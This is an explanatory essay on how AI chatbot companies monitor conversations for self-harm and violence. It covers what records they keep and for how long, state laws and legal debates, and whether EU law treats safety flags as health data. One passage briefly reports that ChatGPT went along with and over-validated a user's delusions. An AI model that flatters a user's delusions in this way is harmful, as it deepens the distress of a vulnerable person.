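# Can data from safety monitoring of AI users be kept from judgments of their fitness?

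## What AI companies record when they monitor users for safety

Companies that run AI chatbots monitor conversations for signs that a user may harm themselves or someone else. These signs include talk of suicide, apparent delusions or mania, and planning for violence. Software flags conversations, and staff read some of them. To protect people, the company may show a hotline number to a user in crisis, text a parent, or, in the most serious cases, contact the police.

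Monitoring also produces data, collectively called safety telemetry: conversation logs, scores from classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "possible self-harm"), reviewers' notes, and account actions such as bans. A safety flag is a mark, made by a classifier or a human reviewer, that a user or conversation may involve a risk of harm. To an outsider, a flag can look much like a finding about someone's mental health or dangerousness, and many institutions would have a use for such a finding. Employers, insurers, licensing offices and family courts all make fitness judgments, which are decisions on whether a person is suitable for a job, insurance cover, a licence, custody of a child or another status.

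Whether data gathered to protect people can be kept out of judgments of users' fitness is disputed. The answer depends largely on which records exist, who holds them, and when they are deleted.

### The path of a flagged conversation

Suppose a ChatGPT user writes about a former colleague over several evenings, and the messages shift from anger to what looks like planning. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how the company handles such cases. Automated systems first analyse what users write and how they behave, using classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through a problem before answering), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. The classifiers run in real time on text, images and audio, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025).

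OpenAI points out that a message can seem harmless by itself but concerning as part of a longer pattern, within one conversation or across several. Software or a reviewer can see a pattern across conversations only if the company has kept the earlier conversations or something computed from them.

Trained staff then read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. OpenAI says it uses people for this because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying the user's intent. The reviewers work in secure systems with limited access and are bound by confidentiality. They may dismiss a case, mark it as low priority, find that the user broke the rules, or escalate the case for closer examination. OpenAI does not explain what happens to dismissed flags, including whether it keeps a record of them.

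If the user has committed what OpenAI calls a "bannable offense", the company disables the account, may ban the person's other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Most enforcement involves only the company and the user.

Investigators review a limited subset of cases with indicators of serious real-world harm. They assess the overall level of risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. When they see an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. This is a referral, which the company makes by its own decision, unlike compelled disclosure, where a warrant, subpoena or court order obliges it to hand over data. OpenAI keeps the referral criteria flexible because a person may never spell out the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. That reason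 is sensible, but the flexibility also means that a referral can rest on an assessment of what someone probably meant.

OpenAI handles conversations about suicide differently. It responds first within the chat, which doesn't require telling anyone outside the company. ChatGPT displays local crisis resources, encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases directs them to emergency help. OpenAI also switches sensitive parts of a conversation to models that it considers better at handling them.

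Safety monitoring can also lead to alerts to other people, which for teenagers go to their parents. A parent can link an OpenAI account to a teenager's with the teenager's permission. The parent cannot read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them by email, text message or push notification if the software and then the reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. OpenAI promises to share only what the parent needs to support the teenager's safety. Its 2025 document also lists emergency responders as possible recipients.

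Adults have had an optional version since May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact first. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short notice with the general reason and no transcript. The sample notice in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* names the user and states that they discussed suicide in a way that "may indicate a serious safety concern". The contact then has a written statement about a named person's mental state.

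Under this feature, no conversation goes to human review without a warning to the user. OpenAI's April account mentions no equivalent warning for people whose messages raise a concern about violence. They may find out from a ban or a police officer, or they may never find out. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the legal scholar Christakis (2026) compared the published policies and screens of five chatbots and recommended that providers notify users, where feasible, whenever a conversation goes to review.

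There is evidence that safety monitoring can detect a problem without getting the user help. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) describes tests of the teenage version of ChatGPT by the research arm of Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media for children. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and received no alerts. OpenAI replied that linking two accounts can take hours to take effect and that most of the tests may have ended before the alerts were active. The testers answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. Only accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations ever produced a notice, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed a Reuters story. If that is correct, the alerts depend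 on an accumulated history of conversations, the kind of record that could be reused to judge a user's fitness.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, studied the case of Brooks, a user whose delusions ChatGPT had gone along with. Adler said in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting that the chatbot was over-validating Brooks, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of people responsible for millions of messages and unable to keep up. A system can therefore be able to score a person, and may well store the score, without anyone having helped that person.

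Staff also read chats for reasons other than safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, drew on leaked internal documents to show that people read ChatGPT prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. Christakis found that all five providers reserve the right to have humans read conversations. Google's Gemini was the only one of their chatbots to warn users of this on the screen where they type, telling them not to enter anything they "wouldn't want a reviewer to see".

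### What stays on file, and for how long

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published a retention period for the flag itself, which OpenAI's April account lacks. When its automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the safety classification scores for up to seven. It may keep chats longer where the law requires it, to resolve disputes, or as needed to combat violations of its policy.

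The gap between the two numbers matters a good deal for fitness judgments because a score can outlast the conversation that produced it by up to five years, starting at the end of year two. Anyone who saw the score in year six would have a number suggesting that the person was once a risk. The person would have nothing to counter it with, such as evidence that the "threat" was dialogue for a screenplay. Anthropic's rule covers chats flagged as policy violations. A person in distress may have violated nothing, and the rule does not settle how long a signal about that person is kept.

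Christakis gives less detail about Google. Across the five services, the study found that chats read by reviewers can remain for up to three years after the user deletes them, and that safety scores may be kept for seven years.

OpenAI's published retention periods apply to chats. A chat stays in the user's account until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then removes it from its systems within 30 days, but with broad exceptions. OpenAI may keep a deleted chat if it has already removed the link to the user's account, or if it must keep the chat for security or legal reasons. The security exception may well cover a chat flagged for planned violence, though OpenAI does not say so. The legal exception came up during the lawsuit brought by the *New York Times*, when OpenAI had to explain to users how a court order affected the data they had deleted.

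The table follows the steps in order. OpenAI describes what its staff do but not the files they create, so the entries for review, escalation, bans and police notices are inferences from that description.

| Step | Record it can leave | Who holds it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Prompts, replies, uploaded files | The AI company; in a workplace account, also under the employer's control | OpenAI: until deleted, then up to 30 days, with exceptions. Anthropic: up to 2 years if flagged |
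| Automated detection | Score or flag | The AI company | Anthropic: up to 7 years. OpenAI: no period given |
| Human review | Decision, notes, copy of the chat | The AI company | Christakis: reviewed chats up to 3 years at some services. OpenAI: no period given |
| Escalation | Risk assessment under structured criteria | The AI company | OpenAI: no period given |
| Ban | Account status, links to other accounts, appeal file | The AI company | OpenAI: no period given |
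| Alert to parent or trusted contact | The notice; the trusted contact's details and response | The AI company and the recipient | OpenAI: contact's details for as long as the feature needs them, or longer for legal, security or abuse-prevention reasons. Recipient's copy: no limit |
| Notice to police | The report and anything attached | The AI company and the police | OpenAI: no period given; the police copy is outside its control |

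To keep a banned person from coming back, a company has to store something that identifies them, such as a phone number, a device or a payment card. OpenAI did not specify in its April account what it keeps for this purpose. A list of people banned for violence is about the easiest kind of safety data to pass on and use elsewhere, because the recipient doesn't have to interpret it.

In ChatGPT Enterprise, the workplace version, the employer's administrators decide how long conversations are kept, with a minimum of 90 days according to OpenAI's guidance. The trusted-contact feature is not available in these accounts, so an employee who confides in the chatbot at work has fewer safeguards than someone using a personal account.

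Claude users can opt out of having their chats train new models, but the opt-out does not cover conversations flagged for safety review. Anthropic may still use these conversations to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies or advance AI safety research, according to a clause of its privacy policy reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company terms.

### How many people this touches

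OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the best-known figures. OpenAI estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some users more than once.

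These shares are small, but for every 100 million weekly users they amount to 150,000 people with indicators of suicidal planning and 70,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures are also weekly, so unless the same people recur every week, more people show such signs at some point in a year. A score kept for seven years could flag a great many of them.

None of this is a count of safety flags, let alone of people in danger. OpenAI warned that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. The April account does not give the number of conversations that reach a human reviewer. Newer statistics cover other things, such as time spent. In October 2026, 凤凰网 relayed figures from OpenAI's first report on teenage users, who averaged under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, with fewer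 than 2% using it for more than three hours at a stretch.

### What state laws require

Until recently this monitoring was largely a matter of company policy. Nearly a dozen US states have now passed laws that make part of it compulsory, as described by Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy. The laws apply to operators of "companion chatbots", systems that simulate human conversation. An operator must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm content, and must connect the user to a crisis service such as the 988 lifeline. Most of the laws also require the operator to report aggregate figures on these referrals to a state agency or publish them online. (A referral in this sense sends the user to help. It does not report the user to anyone.)

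None of the laws sets a threshold at which the chatbot must end the conversation. Operators must work out for themselves when a user is "expressing" suicidal thoughts. Several laws require them to use "evidence-based methods" to do this but don't define the term, while Connecticut's refers instead to "clinical best practices and expertise". Oregon's law also covers detecting self-harm "intent", which an operator can often only infer. Hanson knows of no scalable, highly accurate method for predicting suicidal intent outside strict clinical settings, so the statutes require a standard of evidence that the field may not be able to meet.

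Operators can deal with that uncertainty by flagging generously and keeping proof. State attorneys general generally enforce the laws, and in California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington private individuals can sue as well. A company that expects to defend itself in court will want to show that it detected the message and displayed the hotline number, so it may keep a long-lived file on each user even if no statute requires one.

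Hanson goes further and argues that operators must retain sensitive health-related data to detect risk effectively. This puts the laws in tension with data minimisation, the principle of collecting and keeping no more personal data than the purpose needs. The argument is sound for patterns that emerge over weeks, but less obviously right for the core duty in these laws. A chatbot can recognise an explicit statement and display a phone number within a single session, and a company can keep the count it needs for an aggregate report without keeping names.

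### Purpose limitation and function creep

In European law, the rule of purpose limitation forbids an organisation that collected personal data for one stated purpose from using it for an incompatible one. The rule still allows some secondary uses, meaning uses for a purpose other than the original. A company could argue that one such use, training a better suicide detector on flagged chats, is close enough to the original purpose to be compatible. Using the same flags to decide who gets a job is much harder to defend in that way.

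Three invented cases illustrate fitness judgments based on safety monitoring data. A bus company rejects a driver after learning that an AI company once banned the applicant for violent content. A life insurer raises a customer's premium because a classifier flagged the customer for suicide risk four years earlier. A state licensing office refuses a gun permit because of a police file that began with a chatbot company's referral. Many readers will find the third decision more defensible than the first two, and some would say that making such decisions is exactly what a licensing office is for. This difference in reaction is a large part of why the subject is contested.

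Function creep is the usual name for the gradual and contestable spread of a data system beyond the use that justified it. Writers on surveillance had used the term loosely for years before Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Systems acquire new functions all the time, and people often call that innovation. Koops argues that function creep differs because the change is one of kind and those involved do not sufficiently acknowledge it as such. They see it as one more small step, so the debate it calls for does not take place.

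OpenAI began sending alerts to parents of teenagers in 2025 and extended them to adults' trusted contacts in 2026. This gave the system a new function, but it counts as innovation by Koops's standard because OpenAI announced it, users choose whether to enrol, and the purpose is still to get help to a person in distress. A change in Anthropic's terms is closer to function creep. An older wording of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* let the company use flagged conversations to improve its detection and enforcement, including by training models for its trust and safety team. The later wording also lets it use them to advance AI safety research, which is a broader field. The new use is still for safety and does not involve judging anyone's fitness, but a reader would have to compare the two texts to notice the difference.

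An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, argues that definitions like Koops's put too much emphasis on a system's technical properties, and that writers on function creep too often treat it as an exception. The essay holds that creep is normal for algorithmic systems because the capacity to take on new functions is one of their core features. It cites the view that the risk is present whenever anyone holds data. On this view, watching for the moment when a system quietly changes its character, as Koops's account suggests, would mean acting too late, because the seven-year score is already a problem on the day a company decides to keep it.

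## Three views on whether reuse can be prevented

If a stored score is a problem from the day a company decides to keep it, the obvious remedy is not to keep it. This is the no-record view, which holds that only data a company never collects, or soon destroys, is safe from reuse. Many privacy lawyers think that goes too far. They hold the rules view, which would let companies monitor users and keep some records, and would rely on properly enforced legal limits to restrict those records to their purpose. People who hold the justified-reuse view question the shared aim of preventing reuse. They think some reuse is owed to other people and that the law should regulate it instead.

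Few writers fit neatly into one camp, and some of the best arguments for each view come from people who don't draw its conclusion.

### Keep the monitoring and limit its use

The case for rules starts from the harm that monitoring can prevent. Christakis pointed out in June 2026, in the second part of the chatbot study, that a provider cannot step in if it cannot see the conversation. If monitoring prevents even a few deaths, giving it up because someone might later misuse the records seems like a mistake, provided that the law can stop the misuse.

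In the first part of the study, Christakis proposed a "Sealed Mode", a separate and clearly labelled area of a chatbot for talking about health and wellbeing. The company could not use these conversations to train models or choose advertisements, its staff could not sample them at random, and it would have to delete them quickly. Automated checks for imminent self-harm would still run, and a human could review a serious result, but only under set criteria and with a log for auditors. Christakis would add encryption and other technical limits so that users need not rely on a promise alone. People planning crimes might move into the sealed area, so Christakis would have the chatbot refuse or redirect anything there unrelated to health.

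Christakis also wants companies to give users separate controls for safety, product analytics and model training. The separation matters because a purpose limit only works if the stated purpose is narrow enough to exclude some later uses. If a company gives "improving our services" as the purpose for everything, it can defend almost any later use as compatible.

Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, accepts that companies need to monitor users and sometimes escalate a case, but opposes a law that would force them to report more people to the police. Canada's AI minister had to summon OpenAI's executives to find out what their safety policy was, and Geist wants to fix that secrecy first. Geist would require companies to publish their standards for escalation and, every year, the total number of disclosures to law enforcement. If the standards proved too strict, the government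 could write uniform ones. These measures would not restrict anyone's use of a flag, but regulators could hardly enforce such restrictions without knowing what companies do.

In the Future of Privacy Forum's contribution, Hanson asks policymakers to clarify "safe harbors" for chatbot operators, which shield companies from liability if they follow set practices. The request aims to protect companies and doesn't address reuse. It could still help indirectly, because a company that knows which steps satisfy the law has less reason to flag users liberally and store the proof for years. Lawmakers could also make prompt deletion a condition of the protection, though Hanson doesn't suggest this.

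Supporters of rules can also point to medicine, where detailed records have long been kept under legal confidentiality. In *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users* (2025), the Stanford privacy researcher Jennifer King told a committee of the US Congress that data from digital tools built for healthcare "cannot be repurposed outside of the healthcare context" because the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects the relationship between patient and doctor. HIPAA does not cover general-purpose chatbots. An opinion article, *AI's privacy tipping point*, calls for "a HIPAA for chatbots".

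Rules of this kind mostly bind the company that holds the data. An insurer could still ask applicants to download and submit their own chat history as a condition of cover, and no limit on the AI company would stop that. This is only a possibility, but preventing it would take rules on what insurers and employers may ask for and take into account.

### The proposal for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made the best-known proposal for legal protection. In June 2025 he suggested on X that society might need an "AI privilege", and that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". White (2025) quoted the posts in *The “AI Privilege” Delusion* to criticise them. Three months after the posts, Altman (2025) argued in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that people tell chatbots increasingly personal things, and that these conversations should have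 the special protection society already gives the same information when people tell it to a doctor or a lawyer.

Altman meant to keep monitoring and the human review of serious threats. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to reach the parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm.

A legal privilege lets a person keep certain communications out of court even when they are relevant. US courts have not created one for chatbots. *AI Law Center* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Orrick, reports that a federal judge in United States v. Heppner refused to protect a defendant's chatbot conversations under attorney-client privilege or the work-product doctrine, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit. According to Christakis, a second ruling conflicts with Heppner on work product, so that point remains unsettled.

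Arizona legislators tried to create a privilege by statute. The Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would have protected a conversation with an AI if the law protects the same conversation with a human professional. The bill passed the House in February, but BillTrack50 (2026), a site that tracks legislation, lists it as dead from 14 June.

In *Against an AI Privilege*, the legal scholar Ira Robbins opposes a legal privilege for conversations with AI. Robbins finds four features in the privileges that courts recognise: a trusting relationship between people, an enforceable duty of secrecy on the listener, communication for the protected purpose, and a public benefit large enough to justify losing the evidence. A therapist can lose a licence for breaking a confidence, whereas a chatbot has no licence and its maker can rewrite the terms of service. Robbins also expects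 abuse, since people could pass damaging material through a chatbot to hide it from an opponent, and companies could use the privilege to shield their products from scrutiny.

Robbins instead wants confidentiality laws for sensitive settings such as crisis support. They would limit retention and secondary use, require independent audits, and allow emergency disclosure under a judge's supervision. This position is close to Christakis's. The proposals for privilege and for confidentiality share an analogy with doctors, but they would affect fitness judgments differently. A privilege could help a parent in a custody case, where the other side wants the chats as evidence. It would do little for a job applicant, because an employer doesn't need a court's permission to turn someone down. A duty of confidentiality would cover both the AI company's voluntary disclosures and its own later uses of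 the data. Doctors and lawyers also face professional discipline when they break that duty, but Altman's essay doesn't propose anything similar for AI companies.

### Keep no record

A record may outlast the rule that protects it. Companies' own promises can change quickly. Christakis notes that Anthropic did not train its models on consumers' chats until September 2025, when it made such training the default. Altman described advertising as "a last resort" in May 2024, and by February 2026 OpenAI was testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Both companies announced these changes, and neither change involved judging anyone's fitness. But they show that a company's present policy can guarantee little about a score that it keeps for seven years. A company may also be sold, and the buyer may want to use the files it acquires.

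New laws can increase disclosure as well as reduce it. Canada's Bill C-34 would place legal duties on chatbot companies, with penalties of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an article in the Epoch Times, argues that because the duties are unclear, companies will have a strong incentive to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police.

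King told Congress that the incentives to gather consumer data and use it "across multiple contexts are immense", and expected every developer to consider how to make money from what users disclose. Three of the six US developers in King's research appeared to keep chat data indefinitely. The developers' privacy documents are often unclear, according to Stanford's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* (2025), so users have trouble finding out what rights they have.

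Christakis adds that the same stored conversation could be referred to the police, demanded by a government, used as evidence in a lawsuit or stolen by hackers. Limiting one of these leaves the others possible, whereas deletion prevents them all, at least for the company's copy. The International Center for Law & Economics similarly argues that when a system processes a chat without letting the provider read it, the provider generally cannot be compelled to hand over what it "genuinely cannot access".

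Civil-liberties groups make related arguments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wants laws that minimise the personal data that AI companies collect, use, retain and disclose. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (JCCF, 2026) warns that Canadian proposals to regulate AI in the name of public safety could bring private conversations under state surveillance.

However, minimising data is a weaker demand than keeping none. King asks Congress to require that chats not persist across sessions and that health conversations stay out of training data by default. But King also wants developers to track and report harm to users, and vetted researchers to have more access to training data. Some of that requires records. King therefore offers much of the reasoning for the no-record view but doesn't fully hold it.

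There are good reasons to hesitate over a strict no-record rule, because logs can help a user challenge a false flag or help a family trying to prove in court that a chatbot encouraged a suicide. A company that destroys its records also destroys the evidence of its own conduct, and Robbins has a similar worry about a privilege. Under such a rule, that evidence would be lost unless users kept it themselves.

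### Whether function creep is inevitable

The no-record view is strongest if function creep is inevitable. Kornweitz, in the AI Now Institute essay *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, calls it "the modus operandi of any algorithmic system". Kornweitz doubts that purpose limitation can restrain it, because it is not always clear which purposes are incompatible, and the broad mandates of police and intelligence agencies let them override the limit in the name of national security. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes a similar claim from the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, that repurposing data is "all but irresistible" because the statistical tools that sort customers can also sort terrorism suspects.

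Kornweitz adds that a reuse can do harm before it happens. The UN World Food Programme keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, a data company with ties to US intelligence, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to the Americans. The programme said that Palantir had no access to the personal data, but the workers were still afraid. Similarly, if people expect employers to see their safety flags when they apply for jobs, some could stop confiding in chatbots, even if no employer ever sees one.

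Bøge and Lauritsen (2017) argue in *Reassembling surveillance creep* that a surveillance system acquires a new use only when particular people want that use and manage to align the laws, the technology and the other people involved with it. They reject the idea that surveillance spreads by a force of its own. They wrote before Kornweitz and were answering technological determinism in general, the belief that a technology follows its own logic and society adapts to it.

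Their example is the Danish police DNA database, which opened in 2000 for a short list of serious crimes that did not include burglary. Police on the island of Bornholm had a burglary problem, and a new laboratory technique could extract DNA from the cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles that burglars left behind. The law barred officers from registering known burglars, but they found that it let them store unidentified DNA from any crime scene and later compare suspects' samples with it. Other districts copied the practice, and by 2004 unidentified profiles from burglaries made up more than half of the database. In 2005 parliament changed the law to let the police register burglars too.

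A plan to link the DNA databases of all EU countries went much more slowly. Some countries had no database, others could not find a political majority, and much of the software was incompatible. The network was due in August 2011 and was only partly working five years later. Bøge and Lauritsen conclude that creep is not automatic and can be "hard work".

Their history does show that reuse is not strictly inevitable. It gives less reason to trust rules, because the law stopped preventing reuse within five years in the first case, and in the second the delay came largely from practical obstacles that engineers could remove. For safety telemetry, the lesson of Bornholm may be about how laws are drafted. A law that protects conversations but not the scores computed from them would leave a similar loophole.

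Retention matters even if creep isn't inevitable. Suppose, using an invented figure, that there is a constant 2% chance each year that someone puts a given store of flags to a new use. Over seven years the risk is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%. If the company deletes a record after 30 days, the risk for that record is under 0.2%. Someone who expects the rules to hold in any given year could still reasonably want early deletion.

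### When reuse may be owed to other people

The argument for justified reuse has its best-known legal basis in Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the university's Berkeley campus that he intended to kill a young woman, readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the man and then released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." It held that when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person, which can mean warning them, telling the police or taking some other step.

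Some politicians want a comparable duty for AI companies. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting of February 2026, David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, backed a national threshold for reporting users, saying it "looks like" OpenAI had an opportunity to prevent the killings, according to the Lethbridge Herald (2026). In the United States, the extent of any such duty is uncertain. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, expects more lawsuits over companies' responsibility to report, as quoted in The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026).

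In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab acknowledges the appeal of a legal duty to report but argues against it. Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions, and internet providers to report child sexual abuse material on their systems. But an AI company, Diab argues, has to predict violence from fragments of text, usually without knowing whether the user has a criminal record, a psychiatric history or access to a gun. Under a legal duty, companies would report too many people to protect themselves, and users would stop confiding in chatbots. Sending the reports to an independent body of threat assessors first would help sort them, but the assessors would be working from the same fragments. Diab prefers voluntary standards that companies would develop with governments, police and health professionals.

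This is a strong objection to compulsory reporting of every worrying message. It is weaker when a reviewer has read the conversation and concluded that a particular person is in danger. OpenAI already makes referrals in such cases, so much of the dispute is about the threshold for referral and whether the law should impose it.

Tarasoff supports only limited reuse of monitoring data. Protecting potential victims is one purpose of the monitoring, so warning them may not be a secondary use. The duty arises from a present danger and is owed to someone a warning could help. It does not justify telling a bus company about a flag from four years ago, or letting a police report indefinitely count against the person who was flagged.

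Insurance raises a question of fairness between customers. An insurer might have 1,000 customers, of whom 900 will cost it an average of $100 a year and 100 will cost $600. If it can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone $150 to break even. If 300 of the low-risk customers then leave because the price is too high, the break-even price for the rest rises to about $171, and more may leave. Economists call this adverse selection, and Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz published a classic analysis of it in 1976. On this argument, a ban on using accurate information moves the cost of a risk to other customers, who may be no better off than the person it protects.

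Applying Rothschild and Stiglitz's argument to safety flags assumes that a flag predicts claims. Even if it does, insurers have other ways to limit the problem. Many US life insurance policies exclude suicide in the first two years, which discourages people from buying cover with suicide in mind and requires no access to anyone's conversations. A society may also decide to spread some costs, particularly if the alternative is to charge people more for having asked for help.

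France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, has made the argument from dangerous work. After a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in 2015, killing all 150 people on board, the BEA recommended clearer rules requiring health professionals to inform the authorities when a patient's health is very likely to affect public safety, even if the patient refuses consent. Passengers cannot assess the pilot themselves, so they have to rely on someone else to do it. The same reasoning could extend to bus drivers or people who carry guns at work, but not to most jobs, because an employee's private crisis usually doesn't put the public at risk. The BEA was also writing about professionals who have examined a patient, and their opinion is far more informative than a classifier's score.

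### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about facts. The rules view works only if laws cover inferences as well as conversations, and regulators enforce those laws for as long as the records exist. If enforcement is weak or comes only after the harm, the case for early deletion is stronger. The no-record view depends on chatbots being able to protect people without keeping a lasting file on them. If the only effective protection comes from watching for patterns over several weeks, deleting everything immediately would lead to deaths. The arguments from insurance and dangerous work fail if a flag does little to predict a person's later conduct. The duty to warn could still apply, since it can rest on an explicit threat against a particular person.

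Better evidence would not settle the remaining questions. Even if a flag predicted risk modestly but reliably, someone would still have to decide whether an insurer may charge customers more because of what they said while looking for help, or whether such disclosures should be off limits even when they are informative. A society would also have to decide how many innocent people it is willing to expose to a police visit or a lost job to prevent one death, and whether the number should be the same for both.

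## Whether the law treats a safety flag as health data

In Europe and some US states, health data has stronger legal protection than most other personal information. If a flag labelled "possible suicidal intent" counts as health data, an employer or insurer that wants it faces a ban with a short list of exceptions, rather than the much weaker restrictions that apply to a company's note about an account. The flag is hard to classify because no doctor wrote it and the user may never have mentioned an illness. It is inferred health data, meaning a conclusion about someone's physical or mental health that is drawn from other data and not stated by a clinician or the person.

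### The European definition

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines health data in Article 4(15) as personal data related to a person's physical or mental health, including the provision of health care, which reveal information about their health status. An explanatory recital adds that this status can be past, current or future. The word "future" matters here because a flag for suicide risk is partly a prediction.

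Article 9(1) prohibits processing health data and other "special categories" of data, such as political opinions or sexual orientation. Processing covers nearly everything a company can do with data, including collecting, scoring, storing and sharing it. Article 9(2) lists the exceptions. A company may process health data if the person explicitly consents, or to protect someone's life if the person the data describes is physically or legally unable to consent. A law that serves a substantial public interest can also permit it. Another exception covers medicine, including assessing an employee's working capacity, provided the people handling the data have a duty of professional secrecy.

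None of this text mentions inferences. Between 2022 and 2024, the EU's highest court made it very hard for a company to argue, as it once could, that health data means diagnoses, prescriptions and test results but not a classifier's guess about some chat messages.

### How the Court of Justice came to cover inferences

The first ruling concerned declarations of private interests, not health. Lithuania required the heads of organisations that receive public money to file these declarations, and an ethics commission published most of each one online. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, the case began when one person failed to file a declaration and challenged the resulting sanction. Each declaration named the filer's spouse or partner. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers can infer something about a man's sexual orientation if his partner has a man's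 name.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) held in this case, C-184/20, that publishing the names was processing of special-category data. Data falls into that category if someone can reach the sensitive fact through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". The GDPR bans the processing of data "revealing" political opinions but of data "concerning" health, and the judges rejected a distinction between the two, partly because the GDPR's own definition of health data uses the word "reveal". "Concerning" seems to require a more direct link, so the distinction would have given special protection to a deduction about someone's politics but not to one about their depression.

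A reviewer who reads several evenings of messages and concludes that the user may be suicidal has performed such an operation, and a classifier does something similar with statistics. The flag is an easier case than the Lithuanian names because the ethics commission published only the names and left the deduction to its readers, whereas an AI company makes the deduction itself and stores the result.

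*Special category edition*, an article by the law firm Wyrick Robbins, listed questions the ruling left open, including how weak a link can be and still count, and whether organisations should assume that such inferences are accurate. Accuracy matters here because many safety flags are wrong.

In July 2023, in case C-252/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 9 applies if data can reveal sensitive information about a user or anyone else. It applies even if the information is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to obtain sensitive information. The case arose because Germany's competition authority objected to Meta collecting data on Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps, some of which related to sensitive matters. Meta collected the data through tools such as the embedded "Like" button and linked it to users' accounts.

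A novelist who is falsely flagged for drafting a suicide scene with a chatbot therefore has the same protection as a user in real danger. This is sensible, since someone can lose a job over a false flag as easily as over a true one. A company also cannot avoid Article 9 by saying that it was looking for breaches of its usage policy and had no interest in anyone's health.

Under the Meta ruling, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item. This matters for conversation logs, because a chat history might mix recipes and spreadsheet formulas with a few messages about depression. The company's classifiers can separate out the sensitive messages, but only after it has collected them.

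The third ruling, C-21/23, concerned a German pharmacist who sold pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon, many of which needed no prescription. A competitor sued, arguing that the shop needed customers' consent to handle their health data. The data consisted of names, delivery addresses and order details. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose opinions advise the court but do not bind it, concluded that orders for non-prescription medicines were not health data (LexisNexis, *CJEU Advocate General opinion*, 2024).

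The judges disagreed because an order links a person to a medicine and its uses, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024). Their reasoning applies even if the medicine is intended for the customer only "with a certain degree of probability", or the customer may be buying it for someone else. The seller must explain what it does with the data and get explicit consent.

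This rules out the argument that a flag is too tentative to count as health data because it includes the word "possible". It also covers the common mistake of flagging a user who is asking about someone else. If a woman asks a chatbot what to do about her suicidal brother and the classifier flags her account, the flag is wrong about her but may still reveal something about him, and it falls within Article 9 either way.

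None of these cases involved a chatbot, so applying them to safety flags is an inference, though a strong one. The closest regulatory decision concerns Replika, a companion chatbot. Browning (2026), in *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, reports that Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer in 2025, partly for failing to safeguard "data that may be considered sensitive or psychological in nature". The phrase "may be considered" is cautious, and the decision concerned what users told the chatbot, not a score the company computed about them.

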